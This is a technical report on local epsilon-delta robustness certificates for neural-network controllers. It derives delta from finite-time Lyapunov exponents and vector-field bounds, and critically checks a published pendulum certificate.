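# Local (epsilon, delta) robustness certificates for learned controllers

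## What the certificate claims

A local robustness certificate is a proved bound on how far a small disturbance can move a controlled system off its course. If a disturbance displaces the system's state by less than δ, the allowed perturbation, the resulting trajectory stays within ε, the tolerance, of the trajectory the system would otherwise have taken. The bound is local because it holds only for starting states in a stated region, and usually only for a stated length of time. The proof must cover every state in that region, so a figure computed from sampled states is an estimate rather than a certificate, however many states are sampled.

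In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defended the thesis that founded the modern theory of stability of motion, and during the Cold War engineers applied his methods to aerospace guidance systems that were too nonlinear for other tools. Learned controllers raise the question of stability again. A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that maps a system's state to an action, and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) sets its parameters. A high reward does not limit the effect of a slight displacement. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tilted the torso of a simulated walking robot by 0.0005 degrees and found that the runs had diverged widely after 50 steps.

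### The closed loop and its flow

A controller has no trajectory of its own. Each action changes the environment, and the changed environment determines the next action, so the object to study is the two together, the closed loop. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, write it for discrete time as

s_{k+1} = T(s_k, π(s_k)),

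where s_k is the state at step k, π is the controller, and T is the environment's rule for turning a state and an action into the next state. Once training has ended and π no longer changes, the right-hand side depends on s_k alone. That is a real restriction. A controller with memory fits the scheme only if the state includes the contents of the memory, and a controller that picks its actions at random does not fit it without further work.

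In continuous time the closed loop is a differential equation, dx/dt = F(x). The vector field F gives the direction and speed of motion at each state. The flow map Φ_T takes a starting state to the state reached after time T. In discrete time, the flow map applies the one-step rule once for each step of the horizon. Unfortunately, writers use "flow field" loosely for both the vector field and the flow map, even though we work with them differently. Anyone who has the plant's equations and the network's weights can write down the vector field, but the flow map rarely has a formula and is usually computed by simulation.

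One small example makes this concrete. Take the plant (the control engineer's word for the thing under control)

dx/dt = x + u,

where x is a single number and u is the controller's output. Left alone, with u = 0, any nonzero x grows exponentially. The controller is a single neuron, u = −2 tanh(x), so the closed loop is

dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x).

The loop is at rest where x = 2 tanh(x), at 0 and about ±1.915. The vector field has slope −1 at 0, so nearby states move back towards 0 and this equilibrium is stable. At ±1.915 the slope is about +0.83, and nearby states move away. The two outer equilibria exist because tanh saturates. Its magnitude never exceeds 1, so the neuron's push never exceeds 2 in strength, while the plant's drift grows without limit. Between −1.915 and 1.915 the push is stronger than the drift, and the state returns to 0. Outside that interval the drift is stronger, and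 the state moves away from 0 without limit. The flow map for one unit of time takes 1 to about 0.50 and 2.5 to about 3.39.

The distance between two states with one coordinate is their absolute difference, but states with more coordinates require a choice of norm, which affects δ and ε. Suppose a disturbance moves each of a state's 100 coordinates by 0.05. Its size is 0.05 in the maximum norm, which takes the largest change in any coordinate, and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. Units also affect the result. A norm over an angle and an angular velocity combines two different kinds of quantities, so changing seconds to milliseconds would alter it. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, allows a separate bound for each coordinate, which can be zero if that coordinate is known exactly.

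### Four claims that share two letters

At least four different statements about controllers use ε, δ or both, and a proof of one is easy to mistake for a proof of another.

The narrowest claim is output robustness, which means that changing the network's input by less than δ changes its output by less than ε. This definition does not involve the environment. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a version for controllers that choose from a short list of actions. Their controller is robust at a state if it picks the same action everywhere within a given distance of that state. They call this distance ε, where Lyapunov's definition uses δ, so readers can't tell from the letters alone which quantity is meant. For a 769-node decision tree that plays the video game Pong, they computed the distance at five random states and got values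 between 0.5 and 2.8. They chose this property mainly because it can be checked without a model of the dynamics, which they didn't have for Pong.

Output robustness does not guarantee that nearby trajectories stay close. Suppose a network that always outputs zero replaces the single neuron. No disturbance changes its output, so its output robustness is perfect. The closed loop is then dx/dt = x, and two states that start 0.1 apart are 2 apart after three units of time. The original neuron's output is also nearly constant where it saturates. It changes by less than 0.002 between x = 3 and x = 3.1, yet the gap between trajectories starting at those two states still grows about twentyfold over three units of time.

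Requiring a nearly constant output would do harm on this plant. The drift moves a small x away from 0 at rate x, so a smooth controller must change its output by at least 1 per unit of state to pull x back. The neuron's output is steepest at 0, where it changes by 2 per unit of state, and the loop also draws neighbouring states together fastest there.

A local robustness certificate normally claims finite-horizon closeness. For any starting state in the region and any second state less than δ away from it, the two trajectories stay less than ε apart at every time up to the horizon T. The bound limits only the gap between the trajectories, so both may travel a long way. Nasir and Zenati get their δ from the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories separate over the horizon.

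Lyapunov stability concerns an equilibrium, a state at which the closed loop is at rest:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it for all later time.

Lyapunov stability has no time horizon, and it compares a trajectory with an equilibrium point instead of another trajectory. It must hold for every ε, however small, but it requires only that a suitable δ exist, so a proof may not give an engineer a value for δ.

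A finite-horizon claim can be true at an unstable equilibrium. The running example has such an equilibrium, its upper one, near 1.915. Neighbouring states in this loop separate by a factor of at most e (about 2.72) per unit of time, so over a horizon of 2 any displacement below 0.01 grows to less than 0.08. The claim with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 is therefore correct over that horizon. No δ works for all time, because even a displacement of a billionth makes the state leave the equilibrium permanently. The state ends at 0 if displaced downwards and diverges if displaced upwards.

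An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and trajectories that start close enough to it converge to it. A pendulum hanging without friction is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, since a small nudge leaves it swinging by a small angle forever. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop reaches its target. In the running example, where the target is 0, this region is the whole interval between the two unstable equilibria. The usual tool for proving such a region is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every trajectory in the region.

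Asymptotic stability does not guarantee a small ε for neighbouring trajectories. In the running example, trajectories starting at 1.8 and 1.9 both go to 0, but the one from 1.9 stays longer near the unstable equilibrium, and the gap between them grows from 0.1 to more than 0.7 before it closes.

A good score also does not show that a controller is stable. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on cart-pole, the standard task of moving a cart so that the pole on it stays upright, and extracted a decision tree from it. The tree scored the maximum of 200. When they tried to verify stability, they found that neither the tree nor the original network was stable, because full reward required only that the pole stay above a given height. To get a tree they could certify, they had to train a new one to imitate a classical controller instead of the network. That controller comes with a stability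 guarantee for a linear approximation of the dynamics.

### Three kinds of perturbation

The size δ means little unless the reader knows which kind of disturbance it measures. Three kinds are common, and each enters the equations of the running example differently.

A single displacement moves the state once, at the start. It changes the initial value but not the equation, dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x). All the definitions above that follow a trajectory use this disturbance.

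An error in every observation leaves the plant as it is and feeds the controller a wrong reading at each moment:

dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x + e(t)).

A continuing push acts on the dynamics directly, as a crosswind acts on a drone:

dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x) + w(t).

Suppose the loop is at rest at 0 and then undergoes one of the three disturbances, each of size 0.1. After the single displacement, the state returns to 0. Under the constant sensor error, it settles about 0.2 away from 0, on the side opposite to the error. Under the constant push, it settles about 0.1 away. A certificate for the single displacement is correct in all three cases but describes only the first.

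Besides wind, the push can represent errors in the action or in the plant's equation. An error in the action is a push on this plant because u is added in the equation. If the true drift is 1.1x instead of x, the difference is a push of 0.1x, which stays below 0.05 as long as |x| stays below 0.5.

Everett's model of a feedback loop separates the set of initial states, the bounded noise on each measurement and the bounded noise on each step of the dynamics. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under disturbance, uses separate modules to corrupt observations and actions, and treats a change in the environment's dynamics as a further case.

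The categories are connected in one case. If a single wrong reading is followed by correct ones, the controller takes one slightly wrong action, which slightly displaces the state one step later, and the loop then runs undisturbed. The size of that displacement depends on how much the network's output changed and how strongly the environment responds, so here output robustness does contribute to a claim about trajectories. This covers only a single wrong reading, because errors at every step keep adding displacements, and the δ for a single displacement does not bound their sum.

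Training experiments support the same conclusion. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) disturbed only the starting state of a cooking game, by putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in an empty pot. These changes stay within the rules of the game and do not alter the controller's inputs afterwards. They substantially reduced the reward of standard agents, and Wang and Liu found that existing robust training methods, most of them built against corrupted observations, may not be suited to them. The paper measures distance by the number of such placements, which no norm on a continuous state would describe, so a certificate with a δ in radians or metres does not cover this kind of change.

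Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, ran a broader comparison, with 17 robust training algorithms and 273 perturbation settings. The kind of shift an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict which shifts it handled well. The comparison measured reward and proves nothing about certificates, but it makes it hard to assume that a controller shown to withstand one kind of disturbance will withstand another.

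### What a complete claim must state

A complete claim includes the region of starting states, the norm, the horizon, the kind of perturbation, the model, δ and ε. If any of these is missing, the others are meaningless. The table lists them for two published claims, one about a trained network that holds a simulated pendulum upright and one about the second cart-pole tree.

| | Pendulum (Nasir and Zenati) | Cart-pole (Bastani and colleagues) |
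|---|---|---|
| Region | within 1.60 of upright rest | around upright rest |
| Norm | Euclidean, over angle and angular velocity | largest of four coordinates |
| Horizon | 20 steps | unlimited |
| Perturbation | one displacement of the state | one displacement of the state |
| Model | simulator with a trained network | degree-5 Taylor polynomial with a 3-node decision tree |
| δ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03 |
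| ε | 0.05 | none; the state converges to the goal |

The cart-pole δ is a million times the pendulum's, but comparing them is almost useless because the two claims share only the kind of perturbation. The pendulum claim concerns the gap between neighbouring trajectories anywhere in a fairly large disc, while the cart-pole claim concerns return to a single point. Nasir and Zenati call the pendulum result a formal guarantee, but they took the largest separation rate in the disc from a computed field of values, so the result is strictly an estimate until someone bounds the rate between the computed points.

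Some of the seven items are easy to get wrong. For example, the region must contain the disturbed start as well as the undisturbed one. In the running example, every state with |x| ≤ 1.9 returns to 0, but a displacement of 0.1 can move the state from 1.9 to 2.0, where it diverges.

The reader needs to know whether the bound holds only at the final time or at every time up to it. The inequality behind the pendulum claim bounds the separation after 20 steps, but not at step 10. In some systems, the separation can be much larger at intermediate times than at the final time. If a slow frictionless oscillator, d²x/dt² = −0.01x, starts with a small extra velocity v, its position is off by 10v after a quarter of a period. After half a period, the position error is zero and the velocity error is back to size v, so a bound computed from the half-period flow map would show no growth.

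The model is the item that most often goes unexamined, perhaps because it looks like background. Bastani and colleagues proved stability for a polynomial approximation of the cart-pole equations, and they say that this approximates the true property. For a separate safety check on cart-pole, they used a linear approximation and a horizon of ten steps. The model also includes the controller. On a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree extracted from a network had played perfectly, but a solver then found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that start, though nobody could rule out that it failed from others. A proof about the tree or a counterexample to it therefore does not necessarily hold for the network.

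Even the clock is part of the model. The equation dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x) assumes that the neuron reads the state continuously. A computer reads it every h units of time and holds its output in between, which gives a different closed loop:

x_{k+1} = e^h x_k − 2(e^h − 1) tanh(x_k).

Each step multiplies a state near 0 by 2 − e^h. For small h this factor lies between 0 and 1, and the state shrinks towards 0, much as in continuous time. When h exceeds ln 3 (about 1.10), the factor is below −1, so the state overshoots 0 by more at each step. The equilibrium is then unstable, although it is stable in continuous time with the same plant and neuron.

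## Deriving δ from the flow map

Simulating a closed loop from a disturbed and an undisturbed starting state, then comparing the final states, shows the effect of that one disturbance. To cover every pair of nearby starting states in a region, Nasir and Zenati measure how strongly the flow map stretches small separations at each starting state, then divide the tolerance ε by the largest stretch in the region to get δ.

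The stretch factor at a state is the largest ratio of final to initial separation between the trajectory that starts there and its close neighbours. Its logarithm divided by the horizon T is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE), written σ:

σ = (1/T) ln(stretch factor), so stretch factor = exp(σT).

The exponent comes from fluid mechanics, where researchers track how drifting particles separate. In *Properties of LCS*, du Toit credits Haller's 2000 and 2001 papers with the idea of using the exponent to find hidden barriers in a flow. *Definition and properties of Lagrangian coherent structures from finite-time Lyapunov exponents* later defined those barriers as the ridges of the FTLE field, the lines along which σ is highest.

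*Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) applies the method to vehicles that steer. A vehicle that follows a fixed policy through a current moves like a passive particle in a flow that combines the water's motion with the vehicle's own, so the same calculation works. The paper uses the ridges to divide the flow into regions within which the cost of reaching the goal is similar. Nasir and Zenati compute the same kind of field for trained agents, both to score an agent's barriers and attractors and to derive a δ.

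### From simulated runs to δ

Their procedure, written here for a continuous state, has seven steps.

1. Choose a starting state s and run the closed loop for T steps to get the final state Φ_T(s).
2. Run it again from a neighbour of s, displaced by a small amount h in one coordinate, and repeat this for each coordinate.
3. Subtract Φ_T(s) from each neighbour's final state and divide by h. The results are the columns of the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of the flow map.
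4. Form JᵀJ and find its largest eigenvalue, λ_max.
5. Set σ(s) = ln(λ_max) / (2T).
6. Do this for many states in a convex region R and take the largest value, σ_max.
7. Choose δ below ε · exp(−σ_max T).

A small displacement v of the starting point becomes Jv at the end, and the squared length of Jv is vᵀJᵀJv. The largest value of this expression over all v of length 1 is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. The stretch factor is therefore the square root of λ_max, which is why a 2 appears in the fifth step.

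On a grid world, where h is one cell, Nasir and Zenati compare each state with a neighbour on one side only. Krishna and colleagues take neighbours on both sides and divide by the distance between them. For a smooth map, this leaves an error proportional to h² instead of h. Krishna and colleagues also divide the logarithm by elapsed time, while Nasir and Zenati's algorithm divides it by the number of steps.

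The computation required grows with the number of starting states times T. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 states in two dimensions and 10¹⁶ in eight. Nasir and Zenati analysed a two-dimensional slice of the state space of a simulated lunar lander with eight state variables, varying its position and holding its velocities, angle and leg contacts at zero. A δ from such a slice would cover changes in the lander's starting position, but not a slight initial tilt.

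When the environment changes with time, as in an unsteady current, σ depends on when the vehicle starts as well as where. Krishna and colleagues note that each new starting time needs a new grid. The closed loops defined above don't need a new grid for each starting time because their next state depends only on their current state.

### A worked case

Suppose that a loop with two coordinates runs for T = 10 steps from some state s. A neighbour displaced by 0.01 in the first coordinate ends 0.02 away in the first coordinate and 0.01 away in the second. A neighbour displaced by 0.01 in the second coordinate ends 0.005 away in the second and not at all in the first. Dividing by 0.01 gives, row by row,

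J = [[2, 0], [1, 0.5]],

JᵀJ = [[5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.25]].

The largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ is 5.052, so the stretch factor is 2.248 and σ is ln(2.248)/10, or 0.081 per step. If 2.248 is the maximum stretch factor over the region, a tolerance of ε = 0.05 gives δ = 0.05/2.248, or about 0.022.

Using the eigenvalues of J itself, 2 and 0.5, instead of JᵀJ would give a δ of 0.025, which is too large. The eigenvalues of J describe only displacements that keep their direction, but the most strongly stretched displacement here starts along (0.995, 0.104) and changes direction. A displacement of 0.024 in that initial direction grows to about 0.054, which is outside the tolerance.

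The exponent drops out of this calculation because the fifth step divides a logarithm by T and the seventh multiplies it by T again. As long as both steps use the same T in the same units, δ is ε divided by the largest stretch factor.

The definition of σ does not justify reusing it at another horizon. Over 20 steps, an exponent of 0.081 would give a stretch factor of 5.05, the square of the ten-step factor of 2.248. This bound is valid if the loop is still inside R after the first ten steps, because the same maximum then limits the stretch over the second ten. If the loop has left R, the ten-step factor does not bound the stretch over the next ten.

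### Why the bound holds

Write L for exp(σ_max T), the largest stretch factor in R. The claim is that for any two starting states s and s′ in R,

|Φ_T(s′) − Φ_T(s)| ≤ L |s′ − s|.

To prove it, let the starting state move along the straight line from s to s′, so that it equals s + r(s′ − s) as r goes from 0 to 1. The whole line lies in R because R is convex. As the starting state moves, the final state traces a curve. By the chain rule, its velocity with respect to r is J(s′ − s), with J evaluated at the current starting state. No stretch factor on the line exceeds L, so the speed is at most L|s′ − s|. Since r goes from 0 to 1, the curve is at most L|s′ − s| long, and the distance between its ends is no greater than its length. Therefore, if s and s′ are less than δ = ε/L apart, the final states are less than ε apart.

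This is the mean value theorem in the form of an inequality. The school calculus version, for functions with a single output, says that the derivative equals the average rate of change at some point in between. This equality can fail for functions with several outputs. For example, a point that goes once around a circle at constant speed has an average velocity of zero, although its velocity is never zero.

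Derivatives describe infinitesimal displacements, but here we use them to bound finite ones. The stretch factor at s alone is therefore not enough, so σ_max must be the maximum over every state the line could cross.

Convexity matters for the same reason. Suppose the region is a corridor that runs around a pillar, and a robot may start anywhere in it. Two starts on opposite sides of the pillar can be close together in a straight line and still lead the robot to different exits. The maximum stretch factor over the corridor may still be small, because the sharp change lies on the part of the line that passes through the pillar, outside the region.

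The starting states must lie in R, but the trajectories may leave it, since J already describes the whole run of T steps. A network built from rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise) has no derivative at its kinks, but its output is continuous there, so the inequality still holds if L bounds the stretch on every smooth piece.

### The pendulum certificate

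The pendulum claim in the earlier table comes from this bound. The task is Pendulum-v1, in which a motor must swing a pendulum up and balance it. Nasir and Zenati used a network someone else had trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions. Within the disc of radius 1.60, the largest exponent they computed over the 20 steps, σ_max, was about 0.7158. The stretch factor is then exp(14.316), about 1.65 million, and dividing ε = 0.05 by it gives the published δ of 3.0 × 10⁻⁸.

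A displacement of that size moves the tip of a one-metre pendulum by about 30 nanometres. It is also finer than the precision of much of the network's input. According to Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, the environment's official page, the observations are 32-bit numbers. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, four times δ, so changing an angular velocity in that range by δ will usually leave the network's input unchanged.

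The same page gives a gravity of 10, a torque limit of 2 and a speed limit of 8, but no time step. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.custom.pendulum*, a reimplementation of the task, has a step of 0.05 seconds. So does a lightly modified copy of the original program that Montanuniversität Leoben hosts. With a mass and length of 1, both programs update the angular velocity ω and the angle θ as follows, where u is the torque and θ = 0 is upright:

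ω_new = ω + 0.05 (15 sin θ + 3u),

θ_new = θ + 0.05 ω_new.

Twenty steps therefore last one second. These equations make it possible to check the certificate against the physics of the task.

### What a grid can miss

The pendulum's σ_max is estimated from computed points only, so it can be far too low. For example, the final state of a one-dimensional flow map might rise from −1 to 1 across a layer of initial states 0.001 wide and be constant on either side. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, the points on either side of the layer have final states 2 apart, so the estimated stretch factor is 20 and the formula gives δ = 0.0025 for ε = 0.05. The true stretch factor inside the layer is 2,000. A displacement of 0.001, less than half the computed δ, can carry the initial state across the layer and move the final state by 2, which is forty times the tolerance.

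A finer grid would detect this layer but could still miss a narrower one between its points. Ruling that out requires bounding J over whole grid cells instead of only at their corners. A later section covers these bounds.

The same gap matters less in fluid mechanics. An oceanographer can locate a barrier from a plot even if the grid misses the top of the ridge, but the only feature of the plot that matters for a certificate is the height of the highest ridge.

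We can expect a ridge inside the pendulum's disc because the motor's torque is limited. At full torque the motor contributes 6 to the bracket in the update for ω, while gravity contributes 15 sin θ, which exceeds 6 once the angle passes about 0.41 radians. A pendulum released at rest beyond that angle falls, whatever the controller does. If the network can hold the pendulum at small angles, motor and gravity must balance at some angle of 0.41 or less, and this balance point separates starts that recover from starts that fall. The outer equilibria of the saturating neuron in the running example, at ±1.915, arise in the same way.

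If the network applies full torque at this balance point and at nearby states, the update equations give a stretch factor of about 80 over 20 steps. The disc reaches 1.60 radians, nearly four times the largest angle at which the motor can hold the pendulum, so it contains the balance point on each side.

### What a positive exponent means

A positive σ_max means some neighbouring trajectories in the region end further apart than they began. The bound is still correct because it limits how much they separate. Nasir and Zenati describe the pendulum result as a guarantee of stability near the equilibrium, but a positive exponent does not support that claim.

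In *Optimal navigation in two-dimensional flows*, Parfenyev (2025) treats a positive Lyapunov exponent as evidence that a route is sensitive to small initial errors. He computed the fastest routes for a self-propelled vehicle carried by a current, with the vehicle's position and heading as the state. In a checkerboard of counter-rotating vortices and in simulated turbulence, the largest exponent along the fastest route was positive, and errors of 0.001 in the starting position and 0.02 degrees in the heading made the vehicle miss its target. In a single steady vortex, the vehicle still came close to the target with errors 25 times as large.

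Parfenyev is right that a disturbance grows over the time the vehicle needs to reach its target. But a positive exponent does not show that the loop is unstable in Lyapunov's sense, because trajectories that converge to a stable equilibrium can have one too. One example is the running example, dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x). With one coordinate, the stretch factor is the speed at the end of the run divided by the speed at the start, much as the gap between two cars widens when they leave a slow zone. At x = 1.9, close to the unstable equilibrium, the state moves at a speed of only 0.0125. About 5.5 units of time later, it passes x = 0.88 at its top speed of 0.533, so the stretch factor is about 43 and σ is about 0.68. The state then slows as it nears 0, and the stretch factor shrinks towards zero.

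For a trajectory that stays at the unstable equilibrium, σ is 0.83 at every horizon, although the smallest perturbation would make it leave permanently. At a horizon of 5.5, a trajectory that settles at the target also has a clearly positive exponent, not far from 0.83.

A positive exponent need not indicate exponential growth. Parfenyev found that errors in the steady vortex grew in proportion to time. If a separation grows by a factor of 1 + t, the factor after 10 units of time is 11, and the formula gives σ = ln(11)/10 ≈ 0.24. The exponential in the bound comes from the definition of σ, and the actual growth may have followed any curve that reaches the same final factor.

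The trained pendulum may well be stable at upright rest. Nasir and Zenati's simulations give some evidence of this, since they show trajectories collecting there, but the σ_max of 0.7158 gives no further evidence.

### The bound covers only the final instant

Because J compares only starting and final states, the bound misses any peak in between, like that of the slow oscillator described earlier. A more extreme case needs only two steps. Let each step of a loop multiply the state by

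A = [[0, 10], [0, 0]].

The first step puts ten times the second coordinate into the first and sets the second to zero. The next step sets both to zero, because A² = 0. With T = 2, all trajectories therefore end at the same point, J is the zero matrix, and every δ satisfies the endpoint bound. But after one step, an initial displacement of 0.04 in the second coordinate becomes a displacement of 0.4 in the first, which is eight times a tolerance of 0.05.

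The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a program has to treat this case separately. Nasir and Zenati's algorithm starts with σ = 0 everywhere and keeps that value if the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ is zero. This is cautious about the final state because it assumes a stretch factor of 1 when the real one is 0. Here it gives δ = ε = 0.05, and the displacement of 0.04 still passes.

The repair is simple in discrete time. Compute the largest stretch factor over R at each step k from 1 to T, call it L_k, and choose

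δ ≤ ε / max(1, L_1, …, L_T).

The 1 accounts for the moment of the disturbance, when the separation already equals the displacement. In the example, L_1 is 10 and δ falls to 0.005. The correction needs no further simulation, because a 20-step run already computes the first 19 steps, but the program has to save the intermediate states as well as the final one.

For the pendulum, Nasir and Zenati give the exponent at step 20 only, which is not enough to make this repair.

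In continuous time, stretch factors at even many instants don't limit how far apart trajectories can get between those instants. That also requires a limit on how fast the separation can grow, which the vector field can provide.

### Jumps and grid cells

The proof also assumes that the flow map is continuous. A controller that chooses from a short list of actions usually violates this assumption. For example, Nasir and Zenati's grid-world agents take the action with the highest predicted value, so their choice switches abruptly where the two highest values cross. Krishna and colleagues point out that policies from optimal control can also be discontinuous, depending on their settings.

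For example, a cart may use a network to rate two charging stations 2 metres apart and drive to the one rated higher. Two starting points on either side of the line where the ratings are equal lead to different stations, even if they are only a micrometre apart. So for a starting point on that line, no δ works for any ε below 2 metres.

Finite differences make the jump look like a steep slope. The estimated stretch factor is 20 with neighbours 0.1 metres apart and 2,000 with neighbours a millimetre apart. A quick test is to halve h and compute J again. If the stretch factor roughly doubles, there is probably a jump between the neighbours. If it stays the same, a jump is less likely but not ruled out, for the reasons given above about grids.

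Keeping the starting region away from the switching line may not help. Two trajectories can start far from the line and reach it at step 15 on opposite sides. The controller then gives them different actions, and they separate by a finite amount, however close they were.

The pendulum's network outputs a continuous torque, and the simulator's limits on torque and speed produce kinks but no jumps. In both the PyTorch and the Leoben programs, the angle in the state does not reset after a full turn. If an analyst wraps it into the range from −π to π before subtracting, this can create an artificial jump, making two nearly identical positions on either side of the bottom appear about 2π apart. Lekien and Ross (2010), in *The computation of finite-time Lyapunov exponents on unstructured meshes*, extended the finite-time Lyapunov exponent to curved spaces such as cylinders. A pendulum's state naturally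 lies on a cylinder because its angle runs in a circle and its velocity along a line.

A grid world has no derivatives because nothing lies between adjacent cells, but the formula still gives a value for δ. With a stretch factor of 2 and a tolerance ε of one cell, δ is half a cell. No other cell is that close, so the certificate covers only the undisturbed start and is trivially true. To cover the adjacent cells, δ must be greater than 1, so ε must be greater than the stretch factor.

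A version of the bound holds on grids, with a chain of adjacent cells replacing the straight line. If moving the start by one cell moves the final state by at most L cells, then moving the start n steps along a path inside the region moves the final state by at most nL cells. With L = 2 and a tolerance of 5 cells, this covers displacements of up to two cells. On a small grid, a program can run the loop from every cell, so the largest one-step change it finds is the true maximum, which proves the bound.

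### Is the pendulum's exponent per step or per second?

A stretch factor of 1.65 million is hard to reconcile with the pendulum's dynamics. The calculations below, which are this report's and not Nasir and Zenati's, combine the published σ_max with the simulator's constants, on the assumption that the trained network ran in the standard environment.

The first check is how far apart two final states can be. Since the speed limit is 8, two angular velocities differ by at most 16. Neither angle can change by more than 8 radians in one second, so two trajectories that begin almost together also differ by at most about 16 in angle. The largest possible distance is therefore about 23, or about 17 if the analysis folds the angle into one turn. A finite difference divides this distance by h. With a distance of roughly 20, the finite difference can reach 1.65 million only if h is near 10⁻⁵ or smaller.

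Nasir and Zenati give no step size for the pendulum case. In their published algorithm, the neighbours are adjacent grid points. At a spacing of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the disc would contain more than 50 billion grid points. They may have used a coarse grid with a separate, much smaller h around each point, which would avoid this.

The physics also gives reason for doubt. If the torque does not react to the displacement, only gravity drives neighbouring trajectories apart. The update equations then limit the stretch factor over 20 steps to about 98, wherever the pendulum starts. The network would have to supply the remaining factor of about 17,000 by changing its torque very sharply between neighbouring states. A network that switches almost instantly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other could do that. Such a network would not fit easily with Nasir and Zenati's description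 of the pendulum's FTLE field as low and flat, because 0.7158 per step means that separations double at every step.

One possible explanation is a mismatch of units. If 0.7158 is a rate per second, as it would be under Krishna and colleagues' convention of dividing by elapsed time, then T in the bound should be 1 second instead of 20 steps. The stretch factor is then exp(0.7158), or about 2.05, and δ is about 0.024, roughly 800,000 times the published value. Because the run lasts exactly one second, a program that didn't divide by elapsed time would also produce 0.7158.

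This explanation is a guess, and one problem with it is that a largest stretch factor of 2.05 is low for a disc that contains the pendulum's balance point. A network at full torque would produce a factor of about 80 there, and a δ of about 0.0006. A coarse grid could have missed the ridge of high stretch factors, or the network may not apply full torque there.

Two more simulations would largely settle whether the exponent is per step or per second. One would start the pendulum at the state where the computed σ is largest, and the other would start it 10⁻⁵ away in the most stretched direction. After 20 steps, the two states should be on the order of ten units apart if the exponent is per step, or about 0.00002 apart if it is per second.

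## Deriving δ from the vector field

The vector field determines how fast two trajectories move relative to each other at any moment. We can derive a bound on that relative motion from the equations alone, without simulation, and use it to bound the separation at every time up to the horizon.

Three such limits are in common use, and they can give very different values of δ for the same loop. A linear loop with two coordinates shows how different:

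dx/dt = Ax, with A = [[−1, 4], [0, −1]].

Each coordinate decays at rate 1, but the second also drives the first with coefficient 4. A state that starts at (a, b) is at e^(−t)(a + 4tb, b) after time t. Since the loop is linear, the difference between two trajectories follows the same formula. The tolerance is ε = 0.05, and the horizon is T = 5 where one is needed.

### Grönwall's inequality

Suppose the vector field F has Lipschitz constant L in a region, so that |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for any two states there. Let d(t) be the distance between two trajectories. It cannot grow faster than their relative speed, so its rate of change is at most L·d(t). It follows that

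d(t) ≤ exp(Lt) d(0).

Because the separation d(t) satisfies d′ ≤ Ld, Grönwall's inequality gives d(t) ≤ d(0)·exp(Lt). The bound holds because the derivative of d(t)·exp(−Lt) is exp(−Lt)(d′ − Ld), which is never positive, so the product never exceeds its initial value d(0). Choosing δ = ε·exp(−LT) and requiring d(0) < δ therefore keeps the separation below ε at every time up to T.

For the linear loop, L is the largest factor by which A lengthens a vector, about 4.24. Over five units of time, the bound allows displacements to grow by a factor of 1.6 billion, so δ is about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹. But in the exact solution, every displacement shrinks to less than 14% of its original length over that time.

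L does not distinguish systems where separations grow from those where they shrink, since it equals 1 for both dx/dt = x and dx/dt = −x. This makes the bound on δ very conservative for feedback systems. In the running example, dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x), the plant's drift has Lipschitz constant 1 and the neuron has 2. With only these two constants, we must add them and use L = 3, which ignores that the neuron opposes the drift. Over a horizon of 5, this gives δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

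Grönwall's bound is still useful when LT is well below 1 or when only the components' Lipschitz constants are known. It doesn't require F to be differentiable.

### The logarithmic norm

Only part of the relative velocity changes the distance between two states, namely the part along the line that joins them. Sideways motion turns the line without lengthening it at that instant. In symbols, with v = x − x′,

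d/dt |v|² = 2 v·(F(x) − F(x′)).

If v·(F(x) − F(x′)) is at most c|v|² for all pairs of states in the region, the previous argument works with c in place of L and gives d(t) ≤ exp(ct) d(0), where c, unlike L, can be negative.

For a matrix A, the smallest possible c is the logarithmic norm,

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix lengthens a vector. Multiplying a displacement by I + hA moves it forward by a short time h, so the quotient is the fastest relative lengthening per unit of time. For the linear loop it is 1.22 at h = 0.1, 1.02 at h = 0.01 and 1 in the limit. With Euclidean lengths there is a shortcut, because μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. That matrix is [[−1, 2], [2, −1]] here, with eigenvalues 1 and −3.

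Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii independently introduced the logarithmic norm in 1958 to bound errors in the numerical solution of differential equations. Söderlind (2006) reports in *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory* that Dahlquist derived bounds that distinguish forward from reverse time. For example, running the linear loop backwards replaces A by −A, which leaves L at 4.24 but raises the logarithmic norm from 1 to 3.

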